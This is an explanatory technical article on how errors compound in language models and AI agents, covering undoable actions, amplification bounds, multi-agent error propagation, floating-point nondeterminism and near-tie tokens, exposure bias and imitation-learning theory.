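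A mistake should matter less when a task can be completed in several ways, but these studies let a model finish the run, so their results depend on the agent as well as the task. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) describes an experiment on ten questions in which researchers corrupted single reasoning steps and let the model continue. The model often still reached the right answer, which suggests that many of the steps were unnecessary. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) gives an example in which changing one step led to failure. A coding agent read a test file at turn 3 and went on to fix a bug. In a rerun, it opened the documentation at that turn instead, never found the right numerical tolerance, and failed. A competent programmer could have opened the test file at turn 4, so the failure probably reflects the agent more than the task.

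The strongest evidence is on whether actions can be undone. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 mistakes that agents made in simulated environments. Before asking any agent to repair them, they checked whether a repair was possible. They demonstrated a fix for 57 mistakes, proved that 15 had none, and could not settle the other 57. In 30 runs, they also checked the state after each action. Nine mistakes became unfixable as soon as the agent made them, and 14 were still fixable when the run ended.

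*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring a state exactly. Someone must have recorded the old state in full, the agent must have the authority to write it back, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. In the Lisbon run, the email to Ana fails the last condition as soon as she reads it. A second email can limit the damage, and *UndoBench* (2026) classes such effects as "compensatable", between reversible and irreversible.

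Waghmare and Sufi applied their scheme to 536 tools that agents can call. In their draft, they labelled 115 of the 203 tools that do more than read information as irreversible. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the 536 tools with an AI's help, only 75 ratings matched the draft. Sufi judged the actions of most of the other tools to be harder to undo than the draft had.

### Which value, and what distance?

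How much an error changes a task's result depends on which value it corrupts. When Newton's method computes a square root, later steps can correct an error in the guess, but an error in the number under the root changes the answer. The effect also varies within a single number. According to *The Detection and Correction of Silent Errors in Pipelined Krylov Subspace Methods* (2024), flipping a trailing bit may do almost nothing, while flipping a leading bit of the exponent can destroy the computation. Language models are similarly uneven. In *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), researchers injected hardware faults into Phi, a small Microsoft model, while it worked on a maths problem. Faults at most of the points they tested left accuracy near 100 percent, but at two points accuracy fell by up to 10 percent. Averaging the effect of errors over a whole task would hide the few places where a mistake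 matters.

The measure also needs a distance between results, and a distance between paths can't replace it. In an experiment reported in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers removed a web agent's first choice of action and let it choose again. One step later, the original and altered runs picked the same action only 28 percent of the time, and the pages they had reached shared about half their words. Both runs could still have ended with the same purchase. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) states formally that distances between texts, or between a model's internal states, do not in general measure error at the task. Someone has to choose what counts as the result and how to compare two results.

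Most agent benchmarks score only success or failure, as Wang and colleagues note, so a total that is £100 too high counts as just as wrong as a scrambled digest. An experimenter can still plant mistakes at many points and count how often a pass turns into a failure, as Guo and colleagues did with programs. This measures the share of mistakes that affect the score, which may differ from the share that matter to the user. When Dokme and colleagues had agents continue from earlier mistakes in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, 84 runs passed the benchmark's test. The original mistake remained in 40 of them, and in some of those the user had paid twice.

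## Can an amplification factor be calculated for a chain of reasoning?

Planting an error in a run shows how much that one error grew. The integral didn't require an experiment, because its formula gives the multipliers. A language model also computes its output from a formula, though a very long one. In principle, someone with access to the model could calculate how strongly each reasoning step responds to the earlier ones, and from that how much an early error should grow.

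### How a small change travels between steps

Li and colleagues derive an amplification factor. They treat each reasoning step as a list of numbers and label the steps y₁ to y_T. The model produces step t from the problem and all earlier steps.

The calculation compares the model's error at step t under two conditions. The error is e_t when the model reads only correct earlier steps, as it usually does in training (a method called teacher forcing), and ê_t when it reads the steps it wrote itself, including any mistakes. The difference between ê_t and e_t is the error added by earlier mistakes.

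To estimate the damage, suppose an earlier step i changes slightly. If steps were single numbers, the slope of the model's output with respect to y_i would tell us how far step t moves. For lists of numbers, we need a table of slopes, the input Jacobian J_i→t. Its spectral norm, ‖J_i→t‖, is the largest factor by which it can stretch a small change. When the errors are small,

ê_t ≈ e_t + J_1→t · ê_1 + J_2→t · ê_2 + … + J_(t−1)→t · ê_(t−1)

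Each ê on the right contains the effects of still earlier errors, so the formula has to be applied to itself again and again. An error in step 1, for instance, can reach step 4 by four routes:

- 1 → 4
- 1 → 2 → 4
- 1 → 3 → 4
- 1 → 2 → 3 → 4

Multiplying the norms along each route and adding the products gives ρ_1, the most that a small error in step 1 can be amplified by the time it reaches step 4. The same procedure gives a ρ for every other starting step.

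The bound concerns the loss, a measure of how wrong the final step is. Li and colleagues prove that the loss when the model runs on its own steps differs from the loss when it runs on correct steps by at most

C₁ · Σ ρ_t ε_t + ½ C₁C₂ · Σ ρ_t (r_1 + … + r_(t−1))²

Here ε_t is the largest error the model makes at step t after a correct history, and r_t is the largest it makes after its own history. C₁ measures how quickly the loss responds to changes in the final output. The first sum adds up the fresh errors from each step, each multiplied by its amplification factor. The second sum is needed because slopes are accurate only for small changes. C₂ measures how quickly the slopes change as the history moves away from the correct one.

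### Small sensitivities can still amplify

Suppose that every step depends on each earlier step with the same sensitivity a. An error has m steps to travel. On the way it can either stop at or skip each of the m − 1 steps in between, and each stop multiplies it by a. Each step in between therefore contributes a factor of 1 + a to the total, and the arrival at the last step contributes a final a:

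ρ = a(1 + a)^(m−1)

With a = 0.1, changing an earlier step by one unit directly changes the next output by only 0.1 units. But the number of routes doubles with every extra step, reaching about 563 trillion over 50 steps. Together, these routes amplify the error about 10.7 times.

| Steps travelled | Effect if a = 0.1 | Effect if a = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 10 | 0.24 | −0.039 |
| 26 | 1.08 | −0.0072 |
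| 50 | 10.7 | −0.00057 |
| 100 | 1,253 | −0.000003 |

The sum of a step's sensitivities to all earlier steps matters more than any single one. If that sum stays below 1 at every step, no error can grow beyond its original size. With a sensitivity of a = 0.1 to each earlier step, the sum passes 1 at step 12, which depends on eleven earlier steps. If each step depended only on the one before it, the same sensitivity would shrink an error tenfold at every step. A long record can therefore make a model less stable even if it is barely sensitive to any one entry.

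The right-hand column shows a weakness of the bound. When the sensitivity is negative, later steps partly cancel an earlier error, and almost none of it is left after 50 steps. But a norm has no sign, so the bound treats these steps like steps that add to the error, and it would be 10.7 in both columns. A small bound is good evidence of stability, but an agent that repairs its mistakes can still have a large one.

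### The bound and the measured gap

Li and colleagues tested the bound on three small models of one to two billion parameters, fine-tuned to carry out graph algorithms, such as one that finds the shortest path through a network of ten points. The models wrote out one to six steps. The results below are for the Bellman–Ford algorithm. The gap is the difference in loss between running on the model's own steps and running on correct ones.

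| Model | Gap at 2 steps | Gap at 5 steps | Bound at 5 steps | Bound divided by gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.08 | 0.83 | 6.9 | 8 |
| Llama-1B | 0.05 | 1.84 | 4.3 million | 2.3 million |
| Gemma-2B | 0.09 | 2.11 | 320,000 | 150,000 |

For Qwen, the bound is about eight times the real gap, which is good for a worst-case estimate. For the other two models, it is useless for predicting the size of the gap. The main reason is C₂, which was about 6 for Qwen but over 3,000 for Llama. From three steps onward, the second sum made up most of the bound for Llama and Gemma. These two models' slopes change so quickly that slopes measured on a correct history give little information about a history with mistakes in it.

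The bound did better at ranking fine-tuning methods. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Gemma by three methods, and for both models, ranking the methods from lowest to highest bound gave the same order as ranking them from smallest to largest gap. For each model, the chance of the orders matching by luck is one in six.

The paper describes the loss as growing exponentially, but its runs are too short to establish this. Qwen's gap at two, three, four and five steps was 0.08, 0.25, 0.47 and 0.83. The quadratic formula 0.05(T − 1)², where T is the number of steps, gives similar values of 0.05, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.80. Quadratic and exponential growth would differ enormously over the hundred or more steps of a long agent run.

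The numbers also aren't strict guarantees, because the proof requires the largest Jacobian norm over all possible inputs, but the researchers used the largest one in their dataset. Computing a Jacobian requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models don't have. Li and colleagues leave tool use to future work.

### A case where errors provably shrink

The same mathematics can prove that errors die out. Li and colleagues study a one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The network receives examples of inputs and outputs and has to work out the weights of the function that produced them. They train it to write out the steps of gradient descent, which starts with a guess at the weights and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the mismatch between its predictions and the examples.

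In the simplest version there is one weight with true value θ*, and each step changes the guess θ to

θ − η(θ − θ*)

where η is the step size. Each step multiplies any error in the guess by 1 − η. With η = 0.4, a mistake made ten steps before the end shrinks to 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 percent of its original size. With many weights, a matrix replaces 1 − η, and errors still shrink if its norm is below 1. The fresh errors from all the steps then add up to a converging series, so extra steps improve the answer.

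Li and colleagues prove that training leads the network to this solution for linear functions, adapting an earlier result, and for quadratic functions, which is a new result. The network is stable for the same reason as Newton's method for square roots. It goes back to the original examples at every step, so an old mistake affects only the current guess.

The proof requires the network's weights to start in a special arrangement. In the quadratic case, it also requires the first guess to already point in exactly the right direction and be at least three quarters of the right length. The result shows that a transformer can learn a stable method, but not whether large language models do so when they reason in words.

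### Training for lower sensitivity

The bound suggests reducing either the number of steps or the sensitivity of each step, and Li and colleagues try to do both in training. They delete some intermediate steps from the training examples so that the model learns to take larger steps. They also round the model's weights coarsely during training, to between one and four bits each, which they expected to make the model less sensitive because it has to keep working despite the rounding.

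Both changes also make individual steps less accurate. On Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, one-bit training cut the sum of the amplification factors from 34.4 to 9.3 and raised the sum of the fresh errors from 1.8 to 2.9. Accuracy rose from 73.1 to 76.2 percent. On Bellman–Ford, one-bit training cut the sum of the amplification factors only from 177 to 144 and raised the sum of the fresh errors from 2.3 to 3.6. Accuracy fell from 75.3 to 69.6 percent, but with four bits it was 80.3 percent. A model can therefore be more accurate overall despite more error at each step if it passes on much less of each error, but there is a limit to how much added error this can offset.

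Across seven tasks, the full method beat the alternatives by 3.5 percent on average, and by 8.2 percent when the inputs were a tenth longer than in training. When the inputs were a fifth longer, every method's accuracy on the graph tasks fell below 25 percent. The measured amplification factors fell three- to eightfold, but lower sensitivity may not have caused the gains, since shorter reasoning and coarse rounding may help a model in other ways.

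### Measuring a team of agents from outside

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) estimate sensitivities without looking inside the model. They study workflows in which several agents pass messages to one another, using a method called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents).

REPA runs each question twice, once normally and once with a planted error. Another language model compares the two runs and scores, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input and output changed for four kinds of error: wrong facts, made-up content, unfaithfulness to the source, and irrelevance. REPA uses many such pairs to fit two matrices for each agent. The first describes how errors in the original material and in other agents' messages change what the agent reads, and the second describes how those changes alter what it writes. REPA then multiplies the matrices along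 each route through the workflow and adds the results, as in Li and colleagues' bound.

For example, suppose a researcher agent passes on 90 percent of one kind of error, a checker agent 30 percent and a writer agent 80 percent. If the writer reads only the checker's notes, 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 22 percent, of the error reaches the final answer. If the writer also reads the researcher's notes directly, that route bypasses the checker and adds 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent, for a total of about 94 percent.

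Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six workflows and three Qwen models, the largest with 122 billion parameters. They used it to rank conditions by how much the final answer would change, given only the size of the planted error and the layout of the workflow. The rank correlation with the measured changes averaged 0.84, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Direct regression, which fits one matrix from the planted error to the final answer and ignores the agents in between, scored 0.47. Accounting for how each agent responds and how the agents are connected clearly improved the ranking.

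REPA's predicted sizes were much less impressive, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for direct regression. On questions about photosynthesis, it ranked the conditions well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its predicted sizes were off by 0.39 on average. Li and colleagues' bound similarly gives good rankings but poor magnitudes.

REPA also doesn't predict how often a workflow will fail. Its scores measure how much the content changes, and an answer can change a lot without becoming wrong. In the main prediction tests, the scoring model received information about the planted error, with an instruction not to use it as evidence, so the scoring wasn't fully blind. REPA also can't be used unless the route that messages will take is known. Yu and colleagues did not test agents that choose their own tools and next steps, or models from other families.

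In their accuracy measurements, a factual error planted in material that every agent read lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received the error, the others could outvote or correct it, and accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points.

Yu and colleagues switched off some of the agents in a workflow, then used a related diagnostic to choose one to restore. The diagnostic compares each agent's decline with the decline it inherited from others. Restoring the chosen agent raised accuracy from about 17 percent to 31 percent, compared with 32 percent for the intact workflow.

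### When the error is a wrong word

Derivatives describe how an output changes when an input changes slightly. But agents communicate in words, and a word like "March" can't be moved a hundredth of the way to "June".

A language model computes with continuous numbers until it writes a token. It calculates a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Under greedy decoding (temperature zero), it writes the token with the highest score, and the text preserves no other information about the scores. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) state in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that a change in the scores leads to a different choice exactly when another token gains more on the top token than the original gap between them.

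Suppose the agent in the Lisbon example gives "March" a score of 12.40 and "June" 12.37. A disturbance that raises the score of "June" by 0.02 doesn't change the text, but one that raises it by 0.04 changes the month, and with it the flight, the hotel and the email. If "March" had led by 5 points, neither disturbance would have mattered. Choosing a token therefore eliminates sufficiently small disturbances except at a tie, where it can amplify even a tiny one into a different token. The derivative of the chosen token is zero wherever it exists, so using it to measure stability would make the agent look completely stable.

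Li and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the chosen token's embedding with an average of the embeddings of all possible next tokens, weighted by probability. The average changes smoothly, so it has a useful derivative, but the model actually continues from the chosen token. If an agent is equally likely to write 6 March or 3 June, half its runs will book the wrong flight. Averaging the dates would give one around 19 April, which no run would book.

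A derivative can still make sense for averages over many runs. If a model samples tokens at random instead of always taking the top one, a small change in the scores makes "June" slightly more likely and slightly raises the share of runs with the right flight. The derivative describes only this success rate, because within any single run the error is either absent or fully present.

### Rounding errors in language models

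Rounding provides a literal test of these ideas because it adds tiny errors to the numbers inside a language model. Most models run in 16-bit formats. The common bfloat16 format keeps two or three significant digits, while float32, which takes twice the memory, keeps about seven.

Because computers round numbers, the order of additions can change the result. In msuiche's example from *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but it gets 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1. Providers process many users' requests together in batches. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that batch size affects how the software splits up long sums, and therefore how it rounds them. So a user can send the same prompt twice and get different answers because the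 service was busier the second time. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), identified this as the main reason model services give varying answers.

Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, at temperature zero, and received 80 different answers, according to a summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The first 102 tokens were identical in every answer, msuiche reports. After the lab rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order in which numbers were added, all 1,000 answers were the same.

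In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on twelve combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size, using greedy decoding so that only rounding could make the answers differ. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, over 90 percent of the answers to a set of maths problems differed between setups in bfloat16, compared with 2.2 percent in float32. On harder problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, the length of its answer to the same problem had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens across setups.

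Agent runs also diverge early. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), repeated runs of an agent built on Qwen3-32B typically diverged at the ninth token with ordinary random sampling and at the 32nd at temperature zero. In one example, a small early difference in reasoning led to a different strategy and the opposite result.

### Near-ties decide which errors matter

Du and colleagues compared answers in bfloat16 and float16, another 16-bit format, and found that between 49 and 100 percent of prompts gave different texts, depending on the model. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the rounding error that had built up inside the network was about the same whether or not the token changed. If errors grew smoothly, the rounding error should have been largest where the texts diverged. The gap between the top two tokens did differ. Its median was about 0.00001 at the point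 of divergence, where about half the cases were exact ties, and about 5.9 for prompts where the texts agreed.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found the same concentration when they changed the batch size from 1 to 32 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. Of 32,640 token choices, 62 (0.19 percent) changed, all of them among the 4.3 percent with the smallest gaps. About half of the disturbances vanished because they were smaller than the spacing between numbers in the 16-bit format.

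A rate of 0.19 percent is enough to make long texts diverge. If changes were independent, the pⁿ formula would give an even chance of at least one change after about 365 tokens, and reasoning models often write thousands. Yuan and colleagues also found that the top two tokens are often very close in probability in reasoning models, so rounding errors have more chances to change which one is chosen.

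The near-ties suggest a remedy that takes little extra computation. Du and colleagues had TinyLlama recalculate its final scores in float32 only when the top two were almost equal, which happened at about 1 percent of steps. The share of maths prompts with identical texts in both formats rose from 41 to 63 percent. Recalculating the scores at every step took much longer and raised the share to only 60 percent, because it also changed choices that had been safe. More precision in part of a calculation doesn't necessarily make the result more stable. When the researchers extended the more precise arithmetic from the final scores into the layers before them, agreement dropped to 44 percent, though running the whole model in float32 raised it to 88 percent.

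Near-ties didn't explain every divergence. In 29 of the 59 prompts where TinyLlama diverged, the gap was too large to trigger the remedy. Du and colleagues attribute those cases to errors that had accumulated earlier in the run.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to train near-ties away by penalising a model whenever its top two tokens were too close. The share of texts that diverged fell from 53.8 to 38.1 percent, but accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The model had fewer fragile choices after training, but those that remained were just as fragile, because changes still happened at gaps as large as before.

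### Different texts, same result

These amplification factors are enormous by any measure of distance between texts. A change in the last digit of a score can add thousands of tokens to an answer, but the effect on results is usually much smaller. When Du and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B write programs in both formats, only 26.2 percent of the texts were identical, but 97.6 percent of the programs had the same outcome when tested.

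Agreement was lower where the model was less sure of the answer. On school maths problems, the same model got 27 percent right in bfloat16 and 28 percent in float16, but 19 problems out of 100 changed between right and wrong, with 9 right only in bfloat16 and 10 only in float16. For Llama-3.2-3B, which solved 66 percent of the problems, only 2 percent changed.

Rounding thus seems to add another source of random variation, without making a model better or worse on average. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the AIME varied between setups with a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, or fewer than three of the 30 problems. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem and averaged the results, the standard deviation fell to 0.37 points in bfloat16 and was no lower in float32.

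A changed token is also different from a mistake. At a near-tie, the model gives both tokens about the same probability, and often they are different ways of phrasing the same thought. Experiments on rounding therefore show that runs split easily, but not that a false statement, once written, makes later statements false.

### Is this chaos?

*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that language models are chaotic, with condition numbers above a million, and that this explains why 23 to 31 percent of runs fail or can't be reproduced in some multi-agent systems.

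Researchers changed the numbers that represent a prompt by tiny amounts and measured how far the model's final internal state moved. Most changes had no effect, so the median sensitivity was exactly zero. A few caused sudden jumps, which raised the average sensitivity into the hundreds of thousands or millions. This pattern fits the finding that about half of all rounding disturbances vanish.

The enormous averages are misleading because sensitivity here is the size of a jump divided by the size of the change that caused it, and the changes were so small that even a tiny jump gives a huge ratio. The largest movement of the internal state was between about 0.0001 and 0.015. In three of the four tests, the gap between the top two tokens stayed the same to four decimal places, so the jumps were far too small to change the model's output. Islam and colleagues note that their measure differs from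 the mathematical condition number, which describes the exact function without rounding. When they averaged over 100 slightly different inputs, the measured sensitivity in one direction fell from over 900 to about 600, close to the 615 that ordinary calculus predicts.

The token changed erratically across a fine grid of inputs. About 16 percent of neighbouring points led to different tokens, in a pattern of several hundred separate patches. But the experiment started from an input adjusted so that the top two tokens were almost exactly tied. The result therefore applies to near-ties, and the experiment did not measure how often they occur.

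In mathematics, chaos usually means that small differences keep growing as a process repeats. Islam and colleagues studied single passes through two models, without generating any text, so they didn't test whether differences keep growing from one step to the next. They also didn't run any multi-agent systems. The failure rates come from earlier publications. The paper's introduction presents their link to rounding as a hypothesis, but the discussion section presents it as an explanation, although none of the paper's experiments tested it.

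## Does training on correct histories make errors compound?

Many researchers have blamed compounding errors on teacher forcing, in which a model learns only from correct histories. When it generates text, it continues from its own words and has had little practice continuing after a mistake. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named this mismatch exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* and warned that errors would quickly accumulate.

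Agents can have the same problem. If an agent learned only from recordings of people booking trips correctly, none of the recordings would show what to do after buying a ticket for the wrong month.

### Two early remedies

In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) tried to give models the missing practice at continuing from their own predictions. Before each word of a training sentence, their program randomly chooses whether the model sees the correct previous word or its own prediction. At first it nearly always chooses the correct word, and it chooses the model's prediction more often as training goes on.

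On photo captions, scheduled sampling raised the BLEU-4 score, which measures overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. Using the model's own predictions from the start of training lowered it to 11.2, because an untrained model predicts almost at random. Replacing the model's predictions with random words gave 29.2, so part of the improvement came from noise in general.

Scheduled sampling can also train a model to make mistakes. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the correct sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk". The fifth word of the correct sentence is "walk", so training pushes the model to write "walk" again. Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that the method is inconsistent, meaning that the model may not learn the true distribution of text even with unlimited data.

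Ranzato and colleagues instead let the model finish the sentence and scored the whole result. Their algorithm starts with ordinary training and gradually has the model write more of each sentence. It beat ordinary training on summaries, translations and captions. No one has to supply a correct next word after a mistake, but a single score doesn't identify which word was wrong.

### Where the quadratic bound comes from

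Roboticists had encountered the problem earlier in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's actions. Teacher forcing is imitation learning with words as the actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that an imitating program's errors can grow with the square of the task's length.

Suppose the learner slips with probability e at each step while it is still on the expert's path. A slip takes it into situations that the expert never visited, where every later action may be wrong. In a run of T steps, a slip at the first step spoils T steps, a slip at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected damage is

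e · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = e · T(T + 1)/2 ≈ eT²/2

With e = 0.001 and T = 100, that is about 5 spoiled steps, compared with 0.1 if each slip spoiled only its own step. The formal bound, T²e, is twice as large. The sum is too high for long runs because it counts a step twice when two slips spoil it. The table corrects for this.

| Steps in the run | Each slip spoils one step | Each slip spoils five steps | Each slip spoils the rest of the run |
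|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5 | 368 |

Errors can grow quadratically even when one slip doesn't cause another. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a formula by Kääriäinen for such a case, in which a learner has to copy one bit repeatedly and accidentally flips it with probability e each time. After a flip, it copies the wrong value just as reliably as it copied the right one. With e = 0.001, about 4.7 of the first 100 copies are wrong on average.

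In the recurrence for errors, this is accumulation, with a = 1. The chance that the current copy is wrong rises by about e at each step, so the sum of those chances grows with the square of the run's length. A quadratic total is therefore not evidence of amplification. The pⁿ formula describes the same kind of slip, but it gives only the chance that a run contains none, while the quadratic bound limits the number of steps that go wrong.

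### DAgger and the cost of a slip

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train the learner on the expert's runs.
2. Let the learner act, and ask the expert what it would have done in each situation the learner reached.
3. Add the expert's answers to the training data and retrain on all of it.
4. Repeat, and keep the version that performs best.

The learner now gets examples of what to do after its own mistakes. Suppose an expert who took over right after a slip would finish at most u worse than if the slip had not happened. Ross and colleagues prove that the learner then finishes at most about uTe worse than the expert, where e is now the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches. If u stays the same as runs get longer, the damage grows linearly, as in the column of the table where each slip spoils five steps.

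The number u plays much the same role as the condition number of a task, and it can be large. For example, if an agent buys the wrong non-refundable ticket, even an expert can't recover the fare. In the worst case u grows with T, which makes the growth in T quadratic again. The learner also has to keep e small over a wider range of situations than the expert's runs contain, and a small model may not be able to do that.

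### Does the length of the run matter at all?

The quadratic bound takes the error rate per step as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) instead studied how well a learner performs after seeing a given number of complete demonstrations. They found that errors need not grow with the length of the task if the learner can match the expert exactly.

They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's runs and the expert's. If p and q are the probabilities that the learner and the expert assign to a complete run, the squared distance is the sum of (√p − √q)² over all possible runs. It is 0 if the two behave identically and 2 if they never produce the same run. If each run is scored between 0 and 1, the learner's average score can fall below the expert's by at most the unsquared distance.

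Suppose one of N possible models matches the expert, and training picks the model that gives the highest probability to n demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared distance is then at most

2 · ln(N/δ) / n

This bound doesn't depend on the length of the run. With a million possible models, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, the squared distance is at most 0.0037, so the distance is at most about 0.06. The learner's average score is then at most 6 points out of 100 below the expert's.

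This doesn't contradict the quadratic bound. Longer demonstrations give the learner more steps to learn from, so the error rate per step can fall as runs get longer. The result requires the model to use the same parameters at every step and the total score to have a fixed range. If every step earns its own points, the loss grows linearly when the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and can grow quadratically when the expert acts at random. Foster and colleagues also trained learners to control a simulated walking robot and to play an Atari game. The gap between the learners' length-adjusted scores and the expert's did not widen in longer runs.

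Real language models probably can't match their targets exactly, especially when a small model learns from a large one. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, using the same distance. They compared the trained model's squared distance from the target with that of the best model available. For ordinary next-token training, the ratio of the first to the second can grow at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. Any method that adds up separate losses for each step has the same limit, including online imitation learning. A learner with unlimited computing power could keep the ratio constant by comparing models on whole sequences.

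Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) narrowed the gap in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*. Their result again uses squared Hellinger distance, but it covers only sequences of zeros and ones and models based on a weighted sum of fixed features, with limits on the weights. Their efficient algorithm keeps the amplification factor at most proportional to the square root of the sequence length or of the number of weights, whichever is smaller. Ignoring constants, the factor for a sequence of 10,000 tokens is at most 100 instead of 10,000.

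They also prove that an efficient learner that must choose a model from the given class can't guarantee slower growth for every number of weights. The proof assumes, as most computer scientists believe, that NP is not contained in BPP, which roughly means that fast randomised programs can't solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. It is still unknown whether an efficient learner could do better with a model from outside the class.

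### A rare context that spoils the common one

Jiang and colleagues give an example in which next-token training leads to a bad choice even with infinite data. Each sequence is 10,000 tokens long. In the common context, each token is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1. In the rare context, which occurs in one in 10,000 sequences, every token is 1.

The model has a single setting, θ, between 0 and 1. At θ = 0, it writes a 1 with 50 percent probability in both contexts. At θ = 1, that probability rises to 73 percent in the rare context and 50.25 percent in the common one. Measured by squared Hellinger distance, θ = 0 is about as good as any setting can be. The total squared distance there is only about 0.0002, even though the model is very inaccurate in the rare context, because it is perfect in the common one.

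Next-token training yields θ = 1. It adds up a penalty for every badly predicted token, and each rare sequence contains 10,000 of them, enough to outweigh the slight damage to each token of the common sequences. But the model still has almost no chance of writing 10,000 ones in a row in the rare context. In the common context, it now writes an average of 25 too many ones, which is half a standard deviation. The squared distance is about 0.06, roughly 300 times the best possible value. With sequences of 100 tokens, it would be only about four times the best possible value.

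This example has no exposure bias, because no token depends on the tokens before it. Errors can therefore grow with length even when a model's mistakes never affect its later predictions, and in that case training the model on its own outputs would not help.

These theorems describe worst cases. Jiang and colleagues prove their limits for models much simpler than large language models, which learn their own features. Experiments are needed to measure how fast errors grow in real models.

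### Two experiments on text, two answers

*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) trained two small models, a 16-layer transformer and an LSTM (an older type of network), on Wikipedia articles. Each model then continued passages of 20 to 60 words, taken either from real text or from its own output. If exposure bias were serious, the continuations of real text should have been much better, and the gap should have grown with longer passages.

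For the transformer, real text improved the scores by less than 1 percent on all five automatic measures. The improvement clearly grew with length on only one of them, a measure of variety, where it rose from 0.2 to 0.8 percent. On a scale from 0 to 5, human raters gave the two kinds of continuation nearly equal marks for quality, such as 3.61 and 3.59 after 60 words. Scrambling the real words did more harm, lowering one score by 6 to 10 percent, but the effect faded as the model went on writing, which He and colleagues called self-recovery.

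Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion with the smallest version of GPT-2, a 117-million-parameter model OpenAI released in 2019. They gave it the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and had it extend each text to as many as 512 tokens. At each token, they compared its predictions with those of an expert, a copy of GPT-2 further trained on Wikipedia. If errors didn't compound, the two models would disagree no more on GPT-2's text than on human text, and their total disagreement would grow linearly with length.

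GPT-2's accumulated error grew faster than linearly. It exceeded the linear level by 61 percent when the model always chose the most likely token, and by 25 to 49 percent under various random sampling methods. The model was the same each time, so the amount of compounding depended partly on how tokens were chosen. Perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts human text, was a poor predictor of this compounding. It correlated almost perfectly with the average error on human text (0.9997), but only weakly with the error on GPT-2's own text (0.40).

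Arora and colleagues describe the growth as nearly quadratic, but it was far below the worst case. Over several hundred tokens, the T²e bound allows a total several hundred times the linear level, while the highest total they measured was 1.7 times that level. Their expert may also have contributed to the disagreement, since it had also learned from human text and had to judge GPT-2's repetitive sentences.

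The test that He and colleagues used has a different weakness, which they acknowledge. A model that ignored everything it had written would get a perfect score. Their passages were also shorter, and they mostly sampled tokens at random, which caused less compounding in GPT-2 too. Together, the experiments suggest that exposure bias was real but modest in small models writing prose. Neither tested whether the text was true, so both could have missed a wrong date in a fluent sentence.

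### Agents that learn from an expert's runs

Agents have more ways to leave the expert's path, because their actions change their environment as well as the text. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that had learned to fix software bugs by imitating Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They turned the record at each turn into a list of numbers and measured how far the two models' records were from Claude's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising more slowly. Distances between Claude's own runs stayed small. Different records can still lead to the same fix, so the growing distance shows drift but not necessarily growing error.

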